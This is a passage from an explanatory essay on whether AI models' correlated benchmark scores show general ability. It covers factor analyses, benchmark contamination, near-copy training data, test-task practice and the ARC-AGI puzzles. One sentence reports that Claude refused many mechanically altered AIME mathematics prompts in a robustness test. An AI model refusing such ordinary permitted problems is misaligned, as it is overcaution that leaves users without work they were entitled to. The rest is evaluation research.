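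Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, which helps explain why safety appeared as a dimension. It could not have appeared in a collection of mathematics, science and coding tests. Ai2 warns that a different mix could produce different dimensions, and all of its models date from March 2025 or earlier. The result still shows that the positive manifold isn't inevitable, since a model can become much better at reasoning without becoming any more likely to refuse to write a phishing email.

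The number of dimensions also depends on the rule for deciding which ones are real. A common rule is to keep a dimension only if it is larger than nearly all those found in random data of the same size. Zhu, Krakauer, and Haznitrama and colleagues each used this rule and kept one dimension. Zhu notes that another team used a looser rule on 60 models and 44 benchmarks and kept eight.

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But one part, in which models completed a grid of shapes in an image, hardly correlated with that average (0.09). This might be a real exception to the general factor, but with at most ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

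### Deep and contingent explanations

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI's Greg Burnham, offers two explanations for the large first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers work on all of them because customers want them all, so the scores still rise together.

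Burnham finds support for both possibilities in the history of AI. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was superhuman at one game and could do nothing else, as one would expect in a contingent world. Early language models were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks, which looks more like a deep world.

A small example shows how far a contingent world can imitate a deep one. Suppose that five skills, say mathematics, coding, law, medicine and translation, have nothing to do with one another. Each developer has a separate team for each skill and divides its budget equally among them. The score on skill i is

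xᵢ = √0.8 × B + √0.2 × eᵢ

where B is the developer's budget and eᵢ is how good or lucky that particular team was. All of these quantities are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Budget then accounts for 80 percent of the variance in each score, and any two skills correlate at 0.8. The first component's share is

(1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 0.84

or 84 percent, and each of the other four components gets 4 percent. That is larger than the general factor in people and in most of the studies of language models, even though work on one skill never helps another. The first component measures money.

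The first component would still be useful. A buyer who knew that a model was excellent at mathematics could correctly predict that it was probably good at law too. But if the developer bought only more mathematics problems, only the mathematics score would rise. And the first component would not help the buyer predict how well the model would do at a sixth skill that nobody had spent money on.

In the probability formula, S now includes the correlations as well as the scores. If separate skills with a shared budget would produce such correlations about as reliably as a general ability would, P(S | G) and P(S | N) are nearly equal, and the correlations hardly change the odds. Burnham reaches the same conclusion without the formula, saying that benchmark scores look much the same whether models have a general ability or separate skills.

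Ilić and Gignac have a related doubt about their own result. They use the term "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence", and leave open whether the models mainly show achievement, meaning learned expertise. Pupils at a good school, for example, may outscore pupils at a bad one in every subject partly because of better teaching.

### Thomson's bonds and the mutualism model

Krakauer cites two psychological theories that explain the positive manifold without a single general ability: Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory of 1916 and the mutualism model that Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006. In both theories, g exists as a statistical pattern, but a single capacity does not have to cause it.

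Thomson supposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. If every test uses a random half of the bonds, and all bonds matter equally, any two tests share half of their bonds. Their scores then correlate at 0.5, roughly the average correlation between tests in humans. If every test uses 80 percent of the bonds, the correlation is 0.8, and the first component of five such tests again explains 84 percent of the variance.

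Different benchmarks test some of the same skills. A law question and a physics question both require a model to read English, follow an instruction, keep track of several facts and give the answer in the right format. A model that is weak at any of these loses marks on both.

In the mutualism model, abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading adds to the child's vocabulary. Once growth has levelled off, each ability is

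xᵢ = kᵢ + M × (the sum of the other abilities)

where kᵢ is the level it would have reached alone and M is the strength of the help. Take five abilities whose kᵢ are independent and vary equally. If M is 0.15, the finished abilities correlate at 0.59, and the first component has 67 percent of the variance, close to Ilić and Gignac's figure. Nobody in this population has a general ability that could be high or low. The general factor is the result of growing up.

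These theories complicate the choice between deep and contingent worlds, because they allow transfer without a single general ability. When a developer trains a model only on mathematics, nothing else improves in the budget example. In Thomson's account, performance on other tasks improves to the extent that they use the same processes. In the mutualism model, the gain spreads from one ability to the next, shrinking along the way. In a deep world, everything improves. These four cases have different implications for whether a model will cope with unfamiliar work, but all are compatible with much the same table of correlations.

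Krakauer thinks the parallel with people has limits, because AI developers build each model to beat the last, train them on much the same internet text and work directly on well-known benchmarks. All three practices could make scores rise together, so a general factor is weaker evidence of one underlying capacity in models than in people, where the inference is already controversial.

### Release dates and model size

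Suppose two benchmarks measure unrelated skills, and their scores don't correlate within either of two generations of models. On both tests, scores within each generation have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the newer generation averages 20 points higher. If a researcher pools equal numbers of old and new models, the correlation between the two tests is 0.8. The difference between generations contributes a variance of 10² = 100 on each test, because each generation's average is 10 points from the pooled average. Differences within a generation contribute 5² = 25, so the correlation is 100/125 = 0.8.

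Real benchmark data often include models of very different ability, which strengthens the correlation between benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that the models with scores on METR's time-horizon test run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will finish in the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from those of other benchmarks. A group of people ranging from toddlers to professors would likewise have a much larger general factor than a group of 30-year-olds, so we can't conclude from the table that language models have a stronger general intelligence than people do.

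Researchers can correct for age by subtracting the score typical for a model's release date and analysing what is left. When Krakauer did this for 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor among 96 models and settings. Correcting for it lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but given the margin of error, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 points.

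Size has a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of adjustable values in a model, according to Zhu. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns's master's thesis at Oxford, treats the dominant factor as largely a stand-in for size. It proposes a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, and which allows for measurement error. This model predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis better than an approach that ignored measurement error. Zhu reports that correcting each score for size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48.

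The correlations shrink after these corrections but stay well above zero, so among models of the same age or size, those that do well on one benchmark still tend to do well on others. This rules out the simplest version of the contingent explanation, in which release dates account for all of the correlation. Differences in budget could still explain what remains, because two developers can release models of the same size in the same month after spending very different amounts on training data.

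Correcting for model size and release date can also remove too much. If larger and newer models really do have more of a single general ability, these corrections subtract part of it. Zhu makes this point about release dates, which reflect better data and methods as well as the passage of time. Even if models do share a single general ability, we would expect the general factor to be strongly linked to size.

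### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer claims that the general factor has weakened. On a suite of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 80 percent among seven models from the following six months, and 64 percent among four later models, from the period when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that developers had all taken the same approach, training bigger models on more text, and then began to specialise.

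The last figure is too uncertain to support this. With only four models and four unrelated benchmarks, chance alone would give the first component about 60 percent on average. Even with seven models, Krakauer found that the first component still reached 64 percent about one time in 20 after the scores were shuffled at random to remove any real correlation. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor. A fall from 92 to 77 percent on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, is somewhat better evidence.

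Even a real fall in the correlations might only reflect models nearing the maximum score. By late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several older benchmarks. When nearly all models score between 90 and 95, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks. Psychologists had the same difficulty with Spearman's finding that g matters less among more able people. Hernández-Orallo describes an experiment in which researchers gave harder problems to the more able group and easier ones to the less able group, and the effect disappeared. He also looked for Spearman's effect among programs entered in a 2015 video-game competition and in a set of simple artificial agents, and did not find it in either.

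After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, and that the average correlation was −0.24. He infers that models specialise, gaining in one area, such as knowledge, at the expense of another, such as code. But removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in it, so each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The budget example, which contains no trade-offs, gives exactly the same number.

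The remaining correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming. These correlations suggest two loose groups of skills beneath the general factor, although they come from only 19 models.

### The "Claude-like" component

Burnham also found a second component in Epoch's data. Tests in which a model works as an agent, for example by operating a computer or running a simulated factory, had positive weights, while tests of vision and the hardest mathematics problems had negative weights. He thought a high score seemed to reflect being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision, and perhaps also at mathematics. A colleague recognized this as the pattern of Anthropic's Claude models. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

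Burnham takes this as a little evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had put its effort into agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The component was only borderline statistically significant, but it matches the misfits that Ho and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench. Both findings come from essentially the same data, so they count as one piece of evidence.

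The component refutes the purest deep world, in which developers can adjust only one general ability. Burnell and colleagues also found evidence against it. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). But both results are compatible with a milder deep explanation, in which a general ability could account for most of the differences between models and each company's priorities for the rest. Psychologists who believe in g similarly accept that some people are better with words than with shapes.

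Zhu tested whether the smaller dimensions contain anything useful by predicting scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, such as customer service and professional documents, a plain average of a model's other scores accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. The gain also appeared on most of the other benchmarks, but it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. A single number captures most of the differences between models on this leaderboard, but probably not all of them.

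### Observations that would separate the explanations

Burnham proposes a test to distinguish the two worlds. It requires a benchmark that measures something unusual, has not leaked into any training data, and has not been worked on by any developer. In a deep world, scores on this benchmark should correlate with the general factor about as strongly as scores on any other benchmark do. In the budget example, a skill that received no money would have zero correlation with the general factor.

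Outsiders don't know what companies train their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would make unusual abilities look more independent of general capability than they are. The test also needs many models, because if ten models gave a correlation of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.9. With 50 models, the range would narrow to about 0.5 to 0.8. The models should also be of similar age, or differences between generations could produce the correlation again.

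Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question. It suggests that one possible deep cause is the length of text over which a model can reason coherently. A model that becomes incoherent after a few pages would do badly at long proofs, large programs and complicated legal questions.

Epoch has also tried something close to Burnham's test, using puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret. Models have improved at these puzzles, although it seems unlikely that any company trained them on that game. Models also do nearly as well at a large programming task in rarely used languages as in common ones. These results are hard to explain if developers have to work on every improvement separately. Both Thomson's theory and the mutualism model can explain them. On Thomson's theory, the puzzles may use many of the same processes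 as games and logic problems that developers did train on.

A correlation across finished models can't show which of these is right, however many models it includes, because the models differ in budget, data, size and design at the same time. Researchers can learn more by training two copies of a model identically, except that one also gets extra mathematics problems, and then testing both on law and translation. If the correlation arises as in the budget example, the two copies should score the same. Controlled transfer experiments like this are harder to run than a factor analysis because they require access to the training.

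## How a model can cover many tasks without transfer

A model can do well on many benchmarks because its training prepared it for each of them. The most direct form of preparation is training on the test questions, which often happens by accident. The least direct is building many versions of a model and releasing the one with the best scores. A check that detects one kind of preparation can miss another.

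### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on much of the internet, including pages that post benchmark questions with their answers. This contamination can also enter later, through the smaller sets of examples developers use to improve a model's reasoning. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They found at least 49.5 percent of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score and has since fixed the error.

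Finding a question in a model's training data doesn't show how much seeing it raised the score, because the model might have answered correctly anyway. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offered four possible values, and the right one depended on an arbitrary secret that nobody could work out from the question. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the secrets for a different half of the tasks. The models got about 25 percent right on tasks whose secrets they had not seen, as expected from guessing, and scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on tasks whose secrets they had seen.

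This shows that exposure alone can raise a score, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to real benchmarks because it depends on the settings Singh chose. Singh included 32 copies of each training example that revealed a secret and applied the extra training at reduced strength.

The simplest way to detect contamination is to look for long stretches of text shared between the test and the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a test question suspicious if more than 80 percent of it is covered by eight-word runs that also occur in the training data. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to examine the model instead, for example by checking whether it assigns unusually high probability to a question's exact wording. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which such signals were weak for modern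 models. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) compared detection methods on 25 models and found that the methods solved only 201 of 335 detection problems.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, recommend looking for questions on which success is weakly or negatively related to success on the rest of the test. If weak models keep beating strong ones on a hard question, the answer may have leaked, or the answer key may be wrong.

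#### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

Examiners can avoid most of this investigation by writing a new test that matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems from 2021. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without AI help.

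The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. The team matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

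Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, and nearly every version in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both tests, and even Phi-2, whose score fell by 6 percent, solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination had inflated some scores but did not account for most of the performance.

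More recent tests of altered problems show a similar divide between leading models and the rest. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) made 13 kinds of mechanical change to the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Most frontier models coped well, though Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Some models with openly available weights lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), experts altered an olympiad problem without changing its answer, and the success rate of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 70 to 20 percent. This result comes from a single problem with edits designed to cause mistakes, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

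A fresh copy of a benchmark doesn't test whether a model's skill transfers to other subjects. A model that had practised on a million other school mathematics problems would do equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k, even if it did poorly in other subjects.

### Near copies

Developers usually try to remove exact copies of test questions from their training data, but a near copy can contain the same solution in different words. One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. Spiesberger and colleagues found a program in Olmo 3's training data that also flattens nested lists, but by a different method.

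They searched about 260 gigabytes of that data for near copies of test questions. A program retrieved the passages closest in meaning to each question, and a language model then judged whether learning to solve the passage would be enough to answer it. Every MBPP task had at least one near copy, as did 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team have described would each have removed less than 7 percent of the matches.

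To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The related benchmark was TrueDetective for MuSR, a reasoning test, and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Copies used in training | Score before | Copied half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66% | 88% | 87% | 28% before, 28% after |
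| MuSR | Near copies | 66% | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28% before, 28–30% after |
| MBPP | Exact | 46% | 63% | 49% | 55% before, 49% after |
| MBPP | Near copies | 46% | 55% | 54% | 55% before, 67% after |

On MuSR, scores improved as much on the half of the questions without near copies in the training data as on the half with them. Keeping some questions secret therefore doesn't protect a benchmark if the training data contains near copies of the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the gain extended to new questions in the same benchmark but not beyond it. The evidence that it went no further is weaker, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective, which may have been too hard to show an improvement. Near copies of MBPP tasks also raised the HumanEval score by 12 points, but both benchmarks consist of short Python tasks, so this is transfer between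 similar tasks.

The first experiments used an unrealistic amount of copying, so the team repeated the MuSR test at their estimate of the natural rate for MBPP, which is four near copies of each copied question per 10,000 training examples. On the half of the questions without copies, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models still scored 10 to 11 points higher than after the same training without any near copies. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the model trained without near copies got worse.

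Rewording the test doesn't reliably correct for narrow preparation. The effect Singh found was almost unchanged after paraphrasing, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained after changes to the structure of the task. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a better check, which is to report a second benchmark from the same subject on which the model scores well above chance. If only the score on the first benchmark rises, narrow preparation is a likely reason.

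### Practice on the type of task

A model can also practise a kind of task without seeing anything close to the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this in 56 models. Around the end of 2023, developers began to describe adding questions and answers to the main training data, or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers compared models from before and after November 2023 using the formula

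A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is the model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, c is the point at which scores start to rise, α is how fast they rise, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same computation. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared and was no longer statistically significant. Giving the extra training only to older models produced a lead much like the one newer models had held.

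For MMLU, the question format mattered most. On a set of school science questions and a test of common sense, newer models had no clear lead when researchers checked which answer a model gave the highest probability. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models scored higher than older ones. Removing the lettered options from MMLU eliminated their lead there. The newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but didn't necessarily know more.

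MMLU tests 57 subjects in one format, so practice with that format can raise scores in law, medicine and history at once. The model can then appear to have learned many subjects when it has only learned the format.

Practice can also make a score more accurate. Many older models that had scored no better than chance on MMLU improved by ten points or more after practice with questions from other benchmarks, so their earlier scores had probably understated what they knew. Equal practice also changed the models' rankings, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and by as many as 21. Equal practice is a good way to compare models, but evaluators need suitable practice data and a way to train each model. It also can't correct for private practice data that evaluators can't match.

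#### Familiar tasks with different rules

Another way to detect practice is to change a rule while keeping the method. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 such tests. In one, the model adds 27 and 62 in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the answer is 100 instead of 89. In others, they swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game, retuned a guitar, or used a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero.

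To check that a model had understood the new rule, the researchers asked it a simpler question, such as what number comes after 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, yet it and the other three models did much worse under the new rules. Some models' accuracy in arithmetic fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed its gap in arithmetic but didn't close it.

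Practice seems to explain some of the results that difficulty doesn't. The models did better in base 16, which programmers often use, than in base 11, although base 16 has more unfamiliar digits. Unusual rules can also make a task harder for anyone, and transposing a melody into another key may require an extra step. Even so, the models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and those that were good at the ordinary version of a task were usually better at the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in one model.

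In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) applied a similar idea to later models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They posed the same 80 programming problems in Python, JavaScript and five obscure languages. GitHub, a website for sharing code, had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck, and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. None solved more than 11.2 percent in any obscure language, even when given the language's documentation and several rounds of error messages.

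The gap reflects the difficulty of the obscure languages as well as their unfamiliarity, so it is weaker evidence of an almost complete failure of transfer than it appears. These languages are deliberately awkward to use. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and an experienced Python programmer would struggle with it too.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, a June 2026 follow-up by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, reversed much of the result. It tested six models on four of the languages with a different harness (the software that sets a model's tools, memory and instructions), which let them edit files and run code. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote Python programs that generated the obscure code, and then debugged those programs. Forbidding this strategy lowered scores by as much as 63 points.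 Their knowledge of Python helped them in Brainfuck, which is transfer, even if it worked by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. The best and worst of the six were 88 points apart, compared with less than 7 on SWE-bench Verified, so scores on the usual coding benchmark did not reflect how widely the models differed in their ability to adapt.

### Training environments for each kind of work

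Developers can also prepare a model for a whole kind of job by building or buying a training environment. This might consist of a simulated airline booking system, a list of customer requests, and a program that checks whether the model handled each request correctly. The model attempts the requests many times, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Developers can then do the same for accounting or insurance claims.

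Epoch AI's Greg Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries is stronger evidence for the contingent explanation of correlated scores than the "Claude-like" component is. If practice in one industry improved a model's work in all the others, developers would have less reason to pay for each separately. Burnham accepts that they may be doing so even though the training transfers well.

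The resulting higher scores can reflect a real and useful skill. A model that has learned to rebook flights in a simulation can probably do it in similar software. But its high score on an airline benchmark gives little reason to expect competence at a job for which nobody built a training environment.

Checks for copied questions don't detect training on the same kind of task. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful check that compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared text and similar meaning. This can find leaked problems, but a command-line test still measures a kind of work the model was trained to do. Examiners could learn more by testing the model on an unfamiliar booking system or an airline's unusual refund policy and measuring how much its performance drops.

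### Choosing the version with the best score

Test results can influence a model even if none of the questions enter its training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use of the same held-out test as one way information from a test reaches a model. Each time developers use the score to decide whether to keep a change, they learn a little about the test.

Picking the version of a model with the best benchmark score can noticeably inflate that score through luck alone. Suppose a company builds 100 equally good versions of a model, each with a 70 percent chance of answering any question correctly, and tests them on 200 questions. Their scores will have a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 78 percent on average, but the version that earned it will score about 70 percent on new questions. Real versions of one model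 tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

A larger suite helps with this problem. If the company chose by the average of 20 such benchmarks, luck would add about 2 points instead of 8.

But choosing by score also favours versions with more relevant training. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training data after extensive benchmark tests. A mixture can win such a comparison because it contains more text that resembles the tests, and that advantage will persist on new questions of the same kind. Retesting with such questions therefore detects versions that won by luck, but not those that won because of more relevant training.

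### Why more tasks don't solve the problem

Suppose a system has only narrow skills, and q is the probability that its training covered any particular task in a suite. If the tasks are independent in this respect, the probability that training covered all n of them is

P(S | N) = qⁿ

where S stands for success on the whole suite and N for the hypothesis of narrow skills, as before. If q is 0.5, a system with narrow skills has less than one chance in a quadrillion of passing 50 tasks. Success would then be overwhelming evidence against narrow skills. If q is 0.99, the probability is 61 percent, and doubling the suite to 100 tasks reduces it only to 37 percent.

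Developers can also read the list of tasks, and if they prepare for everything on it, q is 1 and the length of the list makes no difference. A longer list takes more effort to prepare for, but a company that already trains its models on many kinds of work can manage that, and tasks that share a format take less effort. Jiang and colleagues point out that large suites often combine older benchmarks, which makes leaks harder to trace.

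Making q small is much more effective. If q were 0.1 for each task, a system with narrow skills would have a one in ten billion chance of passing ten tasks. Such tasks are hard to find and to keep unfamiliar, since developers prepare even for puzzles like ARC-AGI that are supposed to test learning.

### Putting everything in the training distribution

People prepare for tests too, and we usually accept this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare practice on benchmarks to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Familiarity also helps with reasoning questions. In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), 33 percent of people who hadn't seen one trick question before gave the tempting wrong answer, compared with 14 percent of those who had. It would be unfair to conclude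 that the people who had seen it couldn't reason.

Psychologists have found that coaching people on parts of an IQ test raises their scores but makes those scores worse predictors of performance on other tasks. Coaching is fine when the test consists of the task people need to do, as when a pilot practises landings in a simulator.

The strongest defense of broad but narrow preparation is that most useful work might eventually be like the pilot's landings. Burnham quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning within the tasks that training covers. Burnham doubts there is any limit in principle. If training covered nearly everything a hospital's staff do, the hospital would have little reason to care whether the model had one general ability or 10,000 separate skills. It could confirm the quality of the model's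 work by testing it on a random sample of the hospital's own tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid objection to their concern about shallow generalization, and Wu and colleagues agree that a model would still be useful if it could do only the ordinary version of a task.

This is convincing as an argument about value, but it doesn't support the inference from many tasks to general intelligence, because accepting it means giving up the claim that success on those tasks shows an ability to handle others. Spiesberger and colleagues ask developers who take this approach to say openly that they no longer keep training and test material separate. They also warn that filling the gaps between known examples may not be equivalent to handling something outside them.

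A system that depended entirely on training for each task would adapt slowly to change. If a government rewrote its tax code or a new disease appeared, someone would have to notice the gap, build suitable training material and update the model. A person with relevant experience could start by reading the new rules. Burnham adds that without much transfer, developers would have to pay for every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark, and progress would stop when the investment did.

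Small tasks would also be a problem for a model without transfer, because each is worth little to the developer. A developer might pay to cover hospital billing, but not the unwritten filing habits of one clinic in Leeds. Yet such tasks make up a good part of many people's jobs.

A system without transfer would also have to prepare separately for combinations of skills. A thousand skills form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, too many to prepare for one at a time. Such a system might translate a contract and calculate tax, but still fail when a client asked it to check the tax clauses in a Portuguese contract. The models that used Python to write Brainfuck combined skills to solve an unfamiliar problem, so the best models of 2026 can already do more than a system without transfer could.

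Developers could also train a model to learn new tasks. If it practised on thousands of tasks, each with rules it had not seen before, it might get better at working out the rules of the next one. That would be transfer, even though developers had deliberately prepared the model for it. Examiners would need to test for it using tasks whose rules had not appeared in the practice.

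## Tests of learning on unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI series

The most direct way to test whether a system can learn new tasks is to give it unfamiliar ones, and François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to do this. Each puzzle or game has its own rule, which the test-taker must discover during the test. The examiners keep the puzzles and games used for official scores private. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent on the newest version, ARC-AGI-3. By November, three companies had models that scored above 97 percent.

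### Chollet's definition

In 2019 Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Suppose two people take the same ten Polish lessons and one ends up speaking the language much better. That person learned more efficiently, unless she already spoke Czech and so knew much of what the lessons taught. A fair comparison has to account for what each learner knew beforehand, how much practice each had, and how far the final test went beyond the lessons.

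Chollet's formula combines these factors:

I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- The scope is the set of tasks that the examiner cares about, and ω is the value placed on each one.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- C is a possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only courses after which the system can solve the task, so a system that learns it only some of the time scores lower.
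- GD, the generalisation difficulty, measures how much the test demands beyond what the practice showed.
- P, for priors, is the relevant information that the system has at the start.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that it gets from practice.

Chollet measures GD, P and E with Kolmogorov complexity, the same measure of program length that Legg and Hutter used. If s is the shortest program that solves the task, then

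P = [K(s) − K(s | start)] / K(s)

GD = K(s | start, r) / K(s)

Here K(s | start) is the number of bits needed to specify s given the system in its initial state, and r is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly during practice. To calculate E, Chollet adds up how much each step of practice reduces the number of bits still needed to specify s, and divides the total by K(s).

An example from Chollet shows why perfect results on training data may not be enough. A program trains on two numbers, −0.75 (labelled "false") and 0.15 (labelled "true"). The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero". This rule fails on the test number, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer rule, which copies the label of the nearest training number, gets it right.

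For example, suppose s takes 1,000 bits and two systems reach the same skill. System A starts with 100 of the relevant bits, gains 400 from practice, and faces a generalisation difficulty (GD) of 0.5, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. System B starts with 800 bits, gains 100, and faces a GD of 0.1, so its ratio is 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. If the designers build in the entire solution, GD is zero and so is the ratio. Deep Blue would therefore have a ratio near zero for chess, as would Block's lookup table for conversation.

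The formula has the same practical problems as Legg and Hutter's. No program can compute K exactly, and the result depends on the reference machine. But Chollet rejects their universal scale and argues that examiners should choose a range of tasks that matter to people. He offers the formula as a guide for building tests and says that other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a conversation, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. This makes efficient learning worth measuring for someone who wants to know how a system will handle unfamiliar work.

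### The grid puzzles

Along with the definition, Chollet introduced a set of 1,000 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. He published 800 and kept 200 private. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker gets a new input grid and has to produce the matching output exactly, including its height and width.

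In one puzzle, each input grid contains several small shapes, some of them more than once. A person might solve it like this:

1. Each output shows just one of the shapes from its input, so the rule must be a way of choosing a shape.
2. In the first pair, the chosen shape might be the largest, the most colourful or the most common.
3. The other pairs leave only one of these explanations, which is that it is the most common.
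4. The solver counts the shapes in the new input and draws the most common one on a grid of the right size.

The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes small numbers, simple geometry, and the understanding that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals. Children have this knowledge by about age four. Knowing many facts should therefore help little, and nobody should need training. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent.

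Chollet acknowledged that nobody had tested whether a good score predicted success at anything else. He hoped that a program able to solve the puzzles could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. But he said this might prove as wrong as Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities, especially if the puzzles turned out to have shortcuts that don't require intelligence.

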